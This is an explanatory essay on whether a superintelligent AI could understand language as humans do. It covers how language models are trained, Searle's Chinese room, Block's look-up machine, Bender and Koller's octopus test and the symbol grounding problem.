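# Could a Superintelligent AI Understand Language as Humans Do?

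## What the question asks, and how language-using machines are made

Philosophers, linguists and artificial intelligence researchers disagree about whether a computer system that uses words well also grasps what they mean. Philosophers argued about this for decades using imaginary machines, and it became a practical question with the language model. A language model is a neural network, a layered mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers train it to predict the next piece of text, and usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. They do this by optimisation, in which a computer automatically adjusts the weights to lower a measured error or raise a measured reward. A harder version of the question concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical system that greatly outperforms the best humans in practically every intellectual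 domain. If people made such a system by optimisation, could it understand language the way humans do?

"The way humans do" can mean at least three things. It can mean the same competence, so that the system answers questions, follows instructions and catches jokes as well as a person does, over the same range of situations. It can mean the same kind of inner workings, so that the competence depends on something like the concepts and mental models that psychologists attribute to people. Or it can mean that the system has experienced what the words refer to, as people have. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, illustrate this third meaning with "tickle", a word that a language model can use although it has never had the sensation.

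The answer could be yes on one reading of the question and no on another. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues that current models have functional understanding within bounded domains, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, but lack embodied, experiential understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that a system might match human abilities through enormous numbers of statistical correlations, without human-style concepts, and ask whether that would be a new, nonhuman form of understanding. Such a system would understand language as humans do if the question is about competence, but not if it is about inner workings. Researchers in the field have split almost evenly over whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language, and this may be partly because they were answering different questions.

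### Does S understand T?

In their review *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), who are two psychologists or cognitive scientists, a philosopher and a computer scientist, try to separate these questions. They rewrite every claim about machine understanding as an answer to "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is the target, the thing understood.

Both letters need to be specified before the question has an answer. If the target is language, T might be the meanings of words, English syntax, or some other aspect of a language. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, adds that a language and the world it describes are different targets of understanding, which call for different evidence, and he thinks that failing to distinguish them has confused the debate.

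S is just as ambiguous. It might be language models as a class, one particular trained model, a trained model with access to the internet, or a model and its human user together. The choice can change the result a good deal. Lin cites GeneGPT, a language model connected to genetics databases, which scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. If S is judged by competence at genomics, the model and the databases have that competence together, and it would be wrong to attribute it to the model alone.

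Chen and colleagues set out two core accounts of understanding and two requirements that a person may add to either. They do not defend a definition of understanding.

On the ability account, understanding something means being able to perform well with it across a suitable range of cases. The account's best-known precursor is Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use. On this view, someone who can use "bottle" appropriately in different contexts understands the word, regardless of what is in their head. The account fits the common practice of comparing AI systems by their test scores. Its persistent difficulty is that a finite set of test results may not show a general ability. A system can do well on a familiar test but do badly when the questions change slightly, and a score becomes weaker evidence once engineers have optimised for it.

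On the model account, to understand something is to have the right internal representation of how its parts fit together. Researchers often call this representation a world model, meaning that its structure mirrors the situation it represents and that the system uses it. The requirement of use matters because, if brain scans showed Newton's law of gravitation encoded in the head of a person who misapplied it at every opportunity, most people would hesitate to say that this person understood the law. The account is also hard to apply in practice, because nobody can observe a representation directly and the methods for inferring one can be unreliable.

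The origin requirement adds that the ability or representation must have come from the right history, or from contact with the thing understood. Chen and colleagues describe an image classifier that labels a picture "class 949", which by itself is a number. On this view, if the classifier understands anything about strawberries, it is because the training pictures were of strawberries and the people who labelled them had strawberries in mind.

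The experience requirement adds that understanding involves conscious experience, either in general or of the thing spoken about. The philosopher Stephen Turner's example is a mother who tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is. The mother means that the girl hasn't experienced love, not that she misuses the word. Chen and colleagues point out that such cases are ambiguous. The experience may be part of the understanding, or the understanding may just be the right representation of love, which a person can acquire only by having been in love. A machine that acquired the same representation another way could understand love on the second view, but not on the first.

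These accounts match the three readings of "the way humans do" only roughly. The competence reading is an ability account that uses human performance as the standard. The reading that requires human-like inner workings is stricter than the model account, because a machine could represent English grammar accurately while being organized quite unlike anything in a brain. The origin reading matches none of the three accounts, because it concerns how a system came to be as it is.

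### Two programs and a falling object

Chen and colleagues test the accounts on two imaginary programs. Each takes a number of seconds and predicts how far an object will fall in that time.

LOOK-UP stores a table of how far objects were observed to fall after one second, two seconds and so on. EQUATION computes d = 0.5 × g × t², where d is the distance, t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared on Earth. For two seconds it returns 0.5 × 9.8 × 4, or 19.6 metres. Because the formula ignores air resistance, EQUATION gets only 76% of the answers right on one particular test, while LOOK-UP gets 83%. Two scientists could agree on all of this and still disagree about which program has the deeper understanding of falling objects.

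If the test score simply is the ability, LOOK-UP wins by seven points, but few people who design tests think of them that way. They usually treat a test as a sample of some wider ability and look for cases the system has not met before. Suppose the table has entries only for whole seconds, and someone asks about 2.5 seconds. EQUATION returns about 30.6 metres, while LOOK-UP has no entry and returns nothing useful. EQUATION now ranks higher, even though we are still using the ability account. The ranking depends on what counts as "a suitable range of cases", so anyone who applies the account has to say what the range is.

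On the model account, EQUATION ranks above LOOK-UP from the start, and would even if their scores were identical. EQUATION represents how distance depends on time, whereas in LOOK-UP that dependence is at best implicit in a list of numbers. Freeborn, whose own account is mainly of this type, offers a way to make the contrast precise. He counts a pattern in data as real when a finite procedure describes the data more compactly than a list would and predicts them much better than chance. LOOK-UP needs another row for every new case, while EQUATION covers indefinitely many cases in one line. On Freeborn's view, a system that only memorises has none of the systematic understanding he describes, one with a compact and widely reliable model has a high degree of it, and most real systems fall in between.

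If we add the origin requirement, the comparison depends on facts that the example leaves out. If the entries in the table came from real measurements, LOOK-UP has a direct link to actual falling objects, air resistance included. That might support the modest claim that it understands how those objects fall in those conditions, but hardly the claim that it understands gravity. We aren't told where EQUATION came from, but its accuracy suggests that measurements shaped it at some point. If they did, it is easier to defend the broader claim that EQUATION understands gravity. So each program may have the better claim to understanding T, for different values of T.

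The experience requirement does not distinguish the programs, since presumably neither feels anything. Chen and colleagues suggest that it may still explain a related intuition about John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person answers Chinese messages by following a rule book. A fluent speaker plausibly has an experience that that person lacks.

The example also shows that what understanding consists in differs from what counts as evidence for it. On the model account, a high test score is at most indirect evidence that a system has the right representation, while on the ability account, finding a good representation inside a system is a reason to expect it to succeed on cases nobody has tried yet. Two people can therefore draw different conclusions from the same score or internal structure without either being wrong about the facts.

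### How a language model is made

People could have typed in the example's table and written its formula by hand, but nobody writes a language model's contents that way.

The process starts by cutting text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and need not mean anything on their own. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, report that a common method splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with the identification numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The network then converts each number into a vector, a long list of numbers that training will adjust. In the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, a mechanism called attention updates each vector using the other tokens in the passage. The vector for "bat" might at first reflect both the animal and the sports equipment. If "baseball" appears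 earlier in the text, attention may remove the animal meaning from the vector.

After many such layers, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), illustrates this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four. The network gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the system picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the passage and repeats the calculation.

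Training begins with a network that predicts badly. The computer shows it real text, one position at a time, and compares its prediction with the token that actually came next. No human needs to label anything, because the text supplies the answers. The measure of error, called the loss, is

loss = −ln p

where p is the probability that the network gave to the actual next token and ln is the natural logarithm. If p is 1, the loss is zero. The tutorial *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 20* (2025) lists the logarithms for several other values: a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.2 gives 1.61, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61. Confidence in the wrong word is expensive.

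The computer averages this loss over a batch of text. It then works out whether raising or lowering each weight in the network would reduce the average, and moves each one slightly in that direction. This is called gradient descent, and the computer repeats it over enormous collections of text. Jurafsky and Martin mention one collection, drawn from web pages, that has 156 billion tokens. The word vectors are among the weights, so the network ends up with vectors that help it predict text.

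Nothing in the formula refers to meaning, truth or the world, but lowering the loss can require a good deal of information about all three. Jurafsky and Martin ask what a network would have to learn in order to complete "The square root of 4 is", name the author of *A Room of One's Own*, or continue a list of roses, dahlias and peonies with the word "flowers". They add that a network may also learn unwelcome associations, such as linking professors only with men after training on enough sentences in which a professor is "he".

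A trained network cannot work purely by LOOK-UP, with a stored entry for every passage. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰ possible passages of ten tokens, and although nearly all of them are gibberish, the sensible ones still far outnumber those that any training collection could hold. A network must therefore produce predictions for passages that were not in its training data. This argument rules out only a pure table. Language models do reproduce some training passages word for word, and experiments are needed to determine how much of their competence comes from memory and how much from something closer to EQUATION.

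Prediction is only the first stage. In instruction tuning, engineers continue the training on examples of requests paired with good responses. They then train the network on human ratings, for which people compare two possible responses and mark the one they prefer. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, someone asks how to embezzle money. The preferred response is a refusal, and the rejected one is the start of an explanation. The computer adjusts the weights so that the network produces the preferred kind of response more often. These later stages alter the same weights that hold the network's knowledge and skills, so Lin warns against thinking of them as a filter over an unchanged core.

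Many recent models are trained further on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) describes the general method. Each training example pairs a question with its correct answer. The model writes a response, an automatic checker compares it with the correct answer and returns a reward, and the computer adjusts the weights to maximize the expected reward. Models trained for reasoning write intermediate text before they answer. Because the reward in this training depends on the answer, the model can arrive at steps that no person wrote. "It only learned to predict what people would write next" therefore incompletely describes how such a system was trained, although the system still produces its output one token at a time.

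### What people design and what training finds

A language model is engineered in the sense that people choose its architecture, the training text, the measure of error, the ratings and the checkable tasks, and can write down every arithmetical step that turns input into output. But they do not choose the value of each weight, and the weights determine which procedure the network carries out. The training process searches for weights that meet the standard of success the engineers have set.

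The specification leaves open a lot about what a network will learn. Freeborn recounts a 2017 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which neural networks learned randomly assigned labels perfectly, which they could do only by memorising them. The same kind of network, trained on real labels, classified new cases well. The architecture allowed either outcome, and the result depended on whether the data had a structure to find. Keller and Eisenmann make the more general point that researchers have failed to predict many capabilities of language models from the objective, the training data and the architecture. Mitchell and Krakauer noted in 2023 that even the people who build these networks had limited intuitions about systems of that size.

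This matters for the model account. Anyone can see what EQUATION represents by reading its formula. To find out what a language model represents, researchers have to look for features and circuits inside the trained network, much as a biologist studies an organism. Knowing the training objective doesn't settle the question either way.

Current systems also process more than text. Many convert images and sound into tokens and process them the same way as words. Many also act through tools. Surrounding software runs part of the model's output as a command, such as a database query, and adds the result to the text the model processes next. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which accepts images as well as text, scored 89.3% by the company's own figures on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings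 as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. Results remain uneven. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on a set of 206 professional tasks but still judged it bad at software engineering.

By definition, a superintelligence would have few such gaps. If using language counts among the intellectual domains, then on the ability account it would also understand language almost by definition. But the definition covers only performance, and leaves open what a superintelligence would represent internally, how its words would connect to the things they are about, and whether it would experience anything.

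## Thought experiments about machines that only manipulate symbols

Philosophers have long imagined systems that seem to use language well without understanding it, to test whether this is possible. Three have shaped the debate: a man in a room with a rule book, a machine with an enormous table of replies, and an octopus that eavesdrops on a telegraph cable. Each produces suitable words by working only on the shapes or patterns of other words. They differ in how well they perform and in what they supposedly lack, so they have different implications for language models.

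### The Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, most people say no, although the story doesn't mention it. Schank's program could give the same answer because it had information about restaurants, which the researchers called a script. Searle disputed the claim that such a program literally understands the story. He used the term "strong AI" for the general view that a computer running the right program really understands and has other mental states. He had no objection to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

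Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines that he is locked in a room. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, along with instructions in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and passing certain symbols back. Unknown to him, they call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, the symbols he returns answers, and the instructions the program. Eventually the instructions become so good, and he follows them so well, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. His answers are equally good in both languages, but he understands the English stories and not a word of the Chinese ones.

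The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarises the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

Some critics objected that understanding comes in degrees. Searle agreed, since he understood English stories fully, French ones less well and German ones even less well. But he thought a computer understood nothing, and that one clear case of no understanding was enough for his argument.

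He also said that his argument did not depend on the details of Schank's program, and the room is easy to update. The rule book could list the weights of a language model and explain how to multiply and add them. A network with 100 billion weights needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, so a man doing one operation per second without stopping would need more than 6,000 years to produce a single token. He would presumably know no more Chinese afterwards than he did at the start.

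### Is the man the right place to look?

According to the systems reply, the man does not understand Chinese, but the larger system does, which includes him, the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. Searle responds by imagining that the man memorises the rules and symbols and does all the calculations in his head. The whole system is now inside him, and he still has no idea which symbol refers to hamburgers. Searle adds that if an input, an output and a program in between were enough for understanding, we would have to say that the stomach understands, since at some level of description it also processes information.

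This answer assumes that a person must understand whatever some system inside him understands. The philosopher Jack Copeland disputes this assumption. He says that parts of our brains solve tensor equations so that we can catch cricket balls, yet most people who can catch a ball could not solve such an equation.

David Cole, Tim Maudlin, David Chalmers and others have taken this further with the virtual mind reply. They suggest that running the program might create a second mind, distinct from both the man and the physical system. Cole imagines the conversation going beyond restaurants. If someone outside asks in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers will not be about Searle's height or breakfast. The same program might also answer in Chinese as one character and in Korean as another, each with its own memories and each denying that it knows the other's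 language. If anyone in the room understands Chinese, it is not Searle, so the fact that he doesn't understand it does not show that nobody does.

Searle complained that the only reason anyone had given for believing in an extra understander was that the answers were good, and whether good answers are enough is the point in dispute. That seems right, so the systems and virtual mind replies do not show that the room understands. But they do expose a gap in his argument. If we restate strong AI as the claim that running the program creates understanding somewhere, the second premise no longer contradicts it, because that premise is only about the man. Searle also needs the claim that nothing else in the room understands, but the story is told entirely from the man's point of view.

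### Cameras, water pipes and other people

Some critics accept that the room lacks understanding and propose adding what is missing. In the robot reply, engineers put the computer inside a robot with a television camera and motors, so that it can look around, walk and hammer nails. Searle notes that this concedes that symbol manipulation alone is not enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some of the symbols he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and, as far as he can tell, just has more rules to follow.

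The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that a man shuffling paper may be the wrong kind of link between a camera and an inner state, but that another kind might be right. He admitted that nobody knew what the right kind was. The robot reply appeals most to people who think words get their meaning through causal connections with things, a view Searle rejected.

In the brain simulator reply, the program reproduces every nerve firing in the brain of a native Chinese speaker. Searle responds with a version in which the man operates a system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The man turns the right valves, and the Chinese answers come out at the end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to produce mental states.

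The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument changes with the pipes. In the original room, Searle could report from the inside that he understood no Chinese. With the pipes, we have to rely on the intuition that plumbing isn't the sort of thing that understands. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn described a case that favors the opposite conclusion, in which surgeons replace someone's brain cells one at a time with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. The person would go on talking exactly as before, but Pylyshyn suggested that, if Searle is right, they would eventually stop meaning anything by it. It is hard to say when that would happen or how the person could fail to notice. This consequence doesn't contradict Searle's view, but it makes the view harder to accept.

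According to the other minds reply, we judge whether other people understand by their behaviour, so we should judge a computer that behaves the same way by the same standard. Searle answers that his question is what we attribute to people when we say that they understand, not how we know that they do. He accepts that we would find it irresistible to credit a robot with a mind if its behaviour matched a human's, but he thinks we would stop once we learned that a formal program explained everything it did.

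This answer risks making understanding irrelevant to everything we use language for. If two creatures behaved identically but only one understood in Searle's sense, mates, rivals and predators would have treated them the same, so natural selection could not have favoured the one that understood. On the ability account, this objection comes close to refuting Searle. It is less serious for someone who accepts the experience requirement, because conscious experience may be real but hard to detect in others. Searle's later writings suggest that he accepted this requirement. By 2010 he was describing the argument's conclusion in terms of consciousness, which the original version hardly supports by itself.

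### Syntax, semantics and a magnet

In 1984 Searle gave a more general version of the argument:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic. Their rules apply to symbols because of their shape.
2. Human minds have contents, or semantics. Thoughts are about things.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it.
4. Therefore programs by themselves neither constitute minds nor suffice for them.

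The third premise now rests on the Chinese room, which Paul and Patricia Churchland attacked in *Scientific American* in 1990. They described a "luminous room" in which someone waves a magnet about. According to James Clerk Maxwell's theory, light consists of electromagnetic waves, and a moving magnet produces such waves. But the room stays dark, so the person wrongly concludes that Maxwell was mistaken. A hand can shake a magnet only a few times a second, while visible light oscillates about 500 trillion times a second. The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that Searle made a similar mistake by slowing the computation down until it no longer looked like understanding, and the man who takes 6,000 years over one token is an extreme case of this.

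Maudlin doubts that speed is decisive. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we would not conclude that we had never understood our own languages. The luminous room shows only that our reaction to the Chinese room might be mistaken. We dismiss the man with the magnet because physicists have a theory that explains how waves produce the effects of light we observe. Nobody has a comparably accepted theory of how computation produces meaning.

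The Churchlands agreed with Searle that the room does not understand Chinese. They thought it used the wrong kind of computation, and that the brain is a network that transforms vectors rather than a system that applies rules to symbols. A language model is also a network that transforms vectors, so their criticism of programs like Schank's does not directly apply to it. Searle's water-pipe argument, if it works, still applies to language models.

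Chalmers questions the first premise with a parody. Recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake. The parody's reasoning fails because a recipe on paper is different from someone baking, and Chalmers thinks Searle's argument fails for the same reason. A written program does nothing by itself, but a computer running it is a physical machine in which voltages cause other voltages, and it may have properties that the written program lacks.

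Searle's answer in 1980 was that the same program can run on silicon, on water pipes or in a man's head, so whatever a particular machine adds is not due to the program. Everything that runs a given program shares a pattern of cause and effect, which includes what it would have done with other inputs. Searle's main disagreement with his critics is over this pattern. He thinks it leaves out what matters about a brain, while they think it may be what matters. In the 1990s he also argued that computation exists only relative to an observer, since someone could interpret the molecules in a wall as running a word processor. Chalmers and Block replied that the wall lacks the required pattern, because nothing about it ensures that it would have responded correctly if someone had typed a different letter.

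### What Searle allows

Searle believed that machines can think, because he considered human beings to be machines that think. He expected that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours would think too, and he left open whether some quite different chemistry could also produce thought, just as a chemical other than chlorophyll might support photosynthesis. But he denied that anything could understand solely because it runs the right program.

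If Searle's argument is sound, it shows that the program would not be the reason for any understanding the computer had, and that the computer's fluency would be no evidence of understanding once we knew that a program explained it. The argument therefore leaves open whether a computer running a language model understands. Searle plainly thought that ordinary computers lacked the necessary causal powers, but he had no account of what those powers were, as several critics complained. Without one, nobody can check whether a given machine has them.

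Robert Wright's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things*, published in Nonzero, argues that language models fatally undermine the Chinese room. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, Wright says that the symbols are gibberish to the machine when training begins and nobody tells it what the words mean, yet it ends up with a representation of their meanings. If so, the rule book in an updated room would be very different from a list of which squiggle follows which. On the model account, that difference could be decisive. Searle would not be persuaded, though, because he would regard the representation as more symbols whose meaning comes from the people who interpret them.

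### Block's look-up machine

The rule book in the Chinese room story is barely described, but Block specified his machine's workings completely in a 1981 paper. There are only finitely many sensible conversations of a limited length, and in Block's thought experiment, programmers have written them all down in advance. The machine finds the conversation so far in its table and prints the reply stored next to it. It could chat about any topic and pass as human, at least until the table ran out. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had raised the same possibility in 1956, as an objection to Alan Turing's proposal that a computer that can pass for a human in conversation should count as intelligent.

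Block's argument concerns intelligence, but it has an obvious counterpart for understanding:

1. A machine could hold a perfectly sensible conversation of any fixed length by looking up every reply.
2. Such a machine would understand nothing.
3. Therefore a perfectly sensible conversation does not suffice for understanding, and it matters how the machine produces its replies.

This conclusion is more modest than Searle's. Block allowed that many different internal structures might produce intelligence and claimed only that some do not.

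The machine could never exist, however. Consider a conversation of just 100 tokens, about a short paragraph, with a vocabulary of 50,000. The number of possible strings is

50,000¹⁰⁰ = 5¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

By comparison, the observable universe contains something like 10⁸⁰ atoms. Counting every possible string overstates what must be stored, because most strings are nonsense and the machine needs only one reply to each thing the other person might say. Suppose the other person contributes 50 of the 100 tokens, and only two choices make sense at each of those positions. This is far too restrictive, but it still gives 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, different conversations. That is about a hundred times the number of weights in a network with ten trillion of them. With ten sensible choices at each position, the total is 10⁵⁰ conversations.

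So no real language model could be Block's machine. Like the smaller calculation in the previous section, this rules out only a complete table. A model might still give acceptable results most of the time by using a large collection of memorised phrases and rules of thumb.

Block's table can be a counterexample to the ability account even though it is impossible to build, provided that account is meant as a definition of understanding. If the question is only whether good conversation is evidence of understanding, the table's size supports those who say it is. No real person or machine can fake open-ended conversation by looking up whole replies, so one that converses well must have some other ability.

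A defender of the ability account can also deny that Block's machine has the relevant ability. *A Loosely Wittgensteinian Conception of the Linguistic Understanding of Artificial Neural Networks* defends a view on which understanding a language is a flexible competence that includes learning to handle new tasks without help, rather than reciting something learned by heart. Block's machine only recites replies from its table. This would be difficult to detect in conversation, since the table would also contain suitable replies to someone teaching it a new game. But the programmers would have worked out those replies beforehand, and the machine would not have learned anything. This seems a reasonable way to keep the ability account, but it makes the account depend partly on how a system produces its behaviour, which is what Block was arguing for.

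### The octopus test

Searle and Block both assume a system that converses perfectly. Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that a system with the wrong kind of training would not converse that well.

In their story, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but is very good at detecting statistical patterns and gradually learns to predict how B will respond to A. One day O feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

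O handles small talk well because it requires little more than sentences that fit together. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult she has invented and asks how B got on with building one. O has no idea what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but B often answered similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A may be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Later, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. O cannot help, and A would discover the deception if she survived.

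The argument depends on a particular definition of meaning. Bender and Koller define it as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is something that a speaker can use it to convey. "Open the window!" belongs in a pair with the intention of getting a listener to open a certain window. To understand an expression is to get from e to i. The argument then runs:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language.
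2. A system whose training data consists only of form never observes the other side of that relation.
3. The forms alone do not contain enough information to reconstruct it.
4. Therefore such a system cannot learn meaning.

They compare the octopus to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary, an example from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad.

The third premise is the weak point. Bender and Koller themselves say that whatever O learned reflects the intentions of A and B and the meanings of their words. People mostly write about the world they live in, so patterns in their writing depend partly on patterns in that world. If messages about ropes regularly mention tying, hanging and snapping, O can learn a good deal about what ropes do without seeing one. O also has only two people's messages to learn from, while a language model's training text includes engineering manuals,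 accident reports and advice on bears. That is a reason to expect that a model could answer A usefully, though it would not show that O or the model could pick out a coconut on a beach.

Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" That was a fair illustration at the time, but it also shows that the octopus story implies a prediction that can be tested on later models. If a text-only model gave A sound advice every time, Bender and Koller could still say that it had not learned meaning, because it had never connected "stick" with sticks. But the bear example would no longer support their case, which would then rest on the definition of meaning and the third premise.

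They also consider a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, with no compiler and no examples of what any program does when it runs. They take the meaning of a Java program to be the function from its inputs to its outputs, which the training data never shows. This idealisation matters because real collections of code often include tests that list an input beside the expected output, and comments that explain what the code does. Text that people write tends to contain some of the information that the thought experiment removes.

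### Stochastic parrots, images and action

A year after the octopus thought experiment, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) gave this criticism its best-known slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. They called a language model a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to their probabilities and without any reference to meaning. When the output seems coherent, they argued, the reader is supplying the coherence, because people communicate by picturing what the other person believes and intends, and do this automatically even when nobody is there.

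This is a good reason to distrust the impression of being understood by a chatbot, but it does not show what the chatbot lacks. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* also argues that generated text cannot reflect an intention to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. But researchers can investigate whether a network has a model of the world, whatever its training objective, and some small networks trained only on sequences of game moves do appear to have a model of the board. The claim about communicative intent is harder to test and may be stronger, though it is less clear-cut now that engineers also train models on people's reactions to their replies.

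Current systems that process images and use tools differ from the octopus in other ways too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system that acts can also observe the results. One that runs code it has written can see whether the code fails, and one that deletes a file can no longer open it. This gives words such as "file" and "delete" the sort of connection to the world that Bender and Koller asked for and that they left out of their Java example. Their argument did not cover such systems, because they defined a language model as one trained only to predict strings. They thought that language models might well become components of a machine that really did understand.

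Van Duijn and colleagues are cautious about how far this goes, because the feedback mostly arrives as text in the model's input and changes the weights only if engineers use it for further training. The model also has nothing physical at stake. As far as they know, nobody has tested whether acting in the world changes how these models represent what words mean. They think current evidence fits neither "stochastic parrot" nor "full understander".

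Someone who doubts that machines understand language only because of the octopus thought experiment should doubt it less if the machine can see and act. Those abilities don't answer the Chinese room argument, because Searle considered adding a camera in 1980 and argued that the system still wouldn't understand.

### How far to trust the intuitions

A thought experiment can refute a claim that one thing is sufficient for another, because one counterexample is enough. If we agree that Block's machine understands nothing, then perfect conversation is not sufficient for understanding, and we need no experiment to show it. But this kind of argument works only if people agree about the case, and they disagree about the Chinese room.

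The philosopher Daniel Dennett criticized Searle's Chinese room as an "intuition pump". Block made a similar complaint in 1980. He wrote that Searle's argument gets its force from the intuition that certain things do not think, and that we should sometimes overrule such intuitions, though his own argument a year later relied on one. Pinker and Cole both describe cases where such an intuition would be wrong. Pinker mentions a science fiction story about aliens who discover that human heads are full of meat and cannot believe that meat thinks. Cole imagines that his neurons are all conscious and find it implausible that squirting chemicals at one another could produce someone who understands English.

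Searle defended relying on what seems obvious. John McCarthy had written that even a thermostat could have beliefs. Searle replied that the study of the mind starts from facts, such as that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, and that a theory that denies this is false. A theory of understanding does have to fit some clear cases, or it would be a theory of something else. But scientists sometimes revise clear cases when they have a good enough theory, as they did when they classified whales as mammals.

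The intuition about Block's machine deserves more trust than the one about Searle's room. We know everything that the machine does, and a programmer thought of each good reply in advance, so we can explain the replies without supposing that the machine understood anything. We know only that the room's rules refer to symbols by their shapes. In 1980 nobody could say what rules would produce fluent Chinese, or what structure those rules would have. As late as 2001 the computer scientist Robert Damper dismissed the scenario as science fiction, because no program came close to what Searle had assumed. Researchers can now study programs that come much closer. Their findings cannot prove that a program is sufficient for understanding, but they give people something more definite to have intuitions about.

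Better performance would not weaken Searle's 1980 argument. He assumed from the start that the program's Chinese was perfect, and he placed no limit on how complicated the rules could be or how anyone arrived at them. A superintelligent program would just be a longer rule book, which the man could follow, given enough time, without knowing what the symbols meant. If the argument is sound, it applies to a superintelligence as much as to Schank's restaurant program.

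## Theories of meaning applied to trained systems

Searle thought the symbols in the Chinese room would mean nothing to the man who handled them. Whether he was right depends partly on what makes any symbol mean something. Philosophers had several theories about this before language models existed, and those theories have different implications for trained networks.

When a language model prints the word "water", the word might be about the liquid in rivers and taps, and so might the state inside the network that led the model to print it. Someone could accept that the printed word is about water but deny that the internal state is.

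### A dictionary with no way out

In 1990 Harnad asked whether someone who knew no Chinese could learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Looking up the character for water leads to other characters, and looking those up leads to more. Because the dictionary is finite, a reader who keeps going must eventually return to an entry they have already visited, and no look-up leads to actual water. Harnad compared this to a merry-go-round. His symbol grounding problem is the question of how a system's symbols could have meaning in themselves, and not only for the people who interpret them.

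In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish Harnad's question from Searle's. Searle asked whether a system understands, while Harnad asked whether its symbols are about anything, which might be true even if the system understands nothing. As a solution, Harnad proposed connecting some symbols to sensory representations of what things look like and which features distinguish them, then defining other symbols in terms of those symbols. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a description.

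In some early AI programs, programmers connected words to what they stood for by hand. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU, developed at MIT in 1968, followed typed instructions to move virtual blocks, and his code specified what "block" and "red" corresponded to. Nobody does this for a language model. Its vector for "water" is close to the vectors for words that occur in similar contexts, but this relates it only to other vectors. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this version of Harnad's symbol grounding problem the vector grounding problem.

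They also found that researchers use the word "grounding" for at least five different relations:

- Referential grounding connects a word or internal state to the thing in the world that it is about, in this case water.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to sensory and motor representations in the same system, such as the look of a full glass or the movements of swimming.
- Relational grounding connects it to other words, such as "liquid", "ice" and "wet".
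- Communicative grounding is the work two speakers do to make sure they are using a word in the same way, as when a waiter asks whether "water" means still or sparkling.
- Epistemic grounding connects it to stored information, such as a database entry for the boiling point of water.

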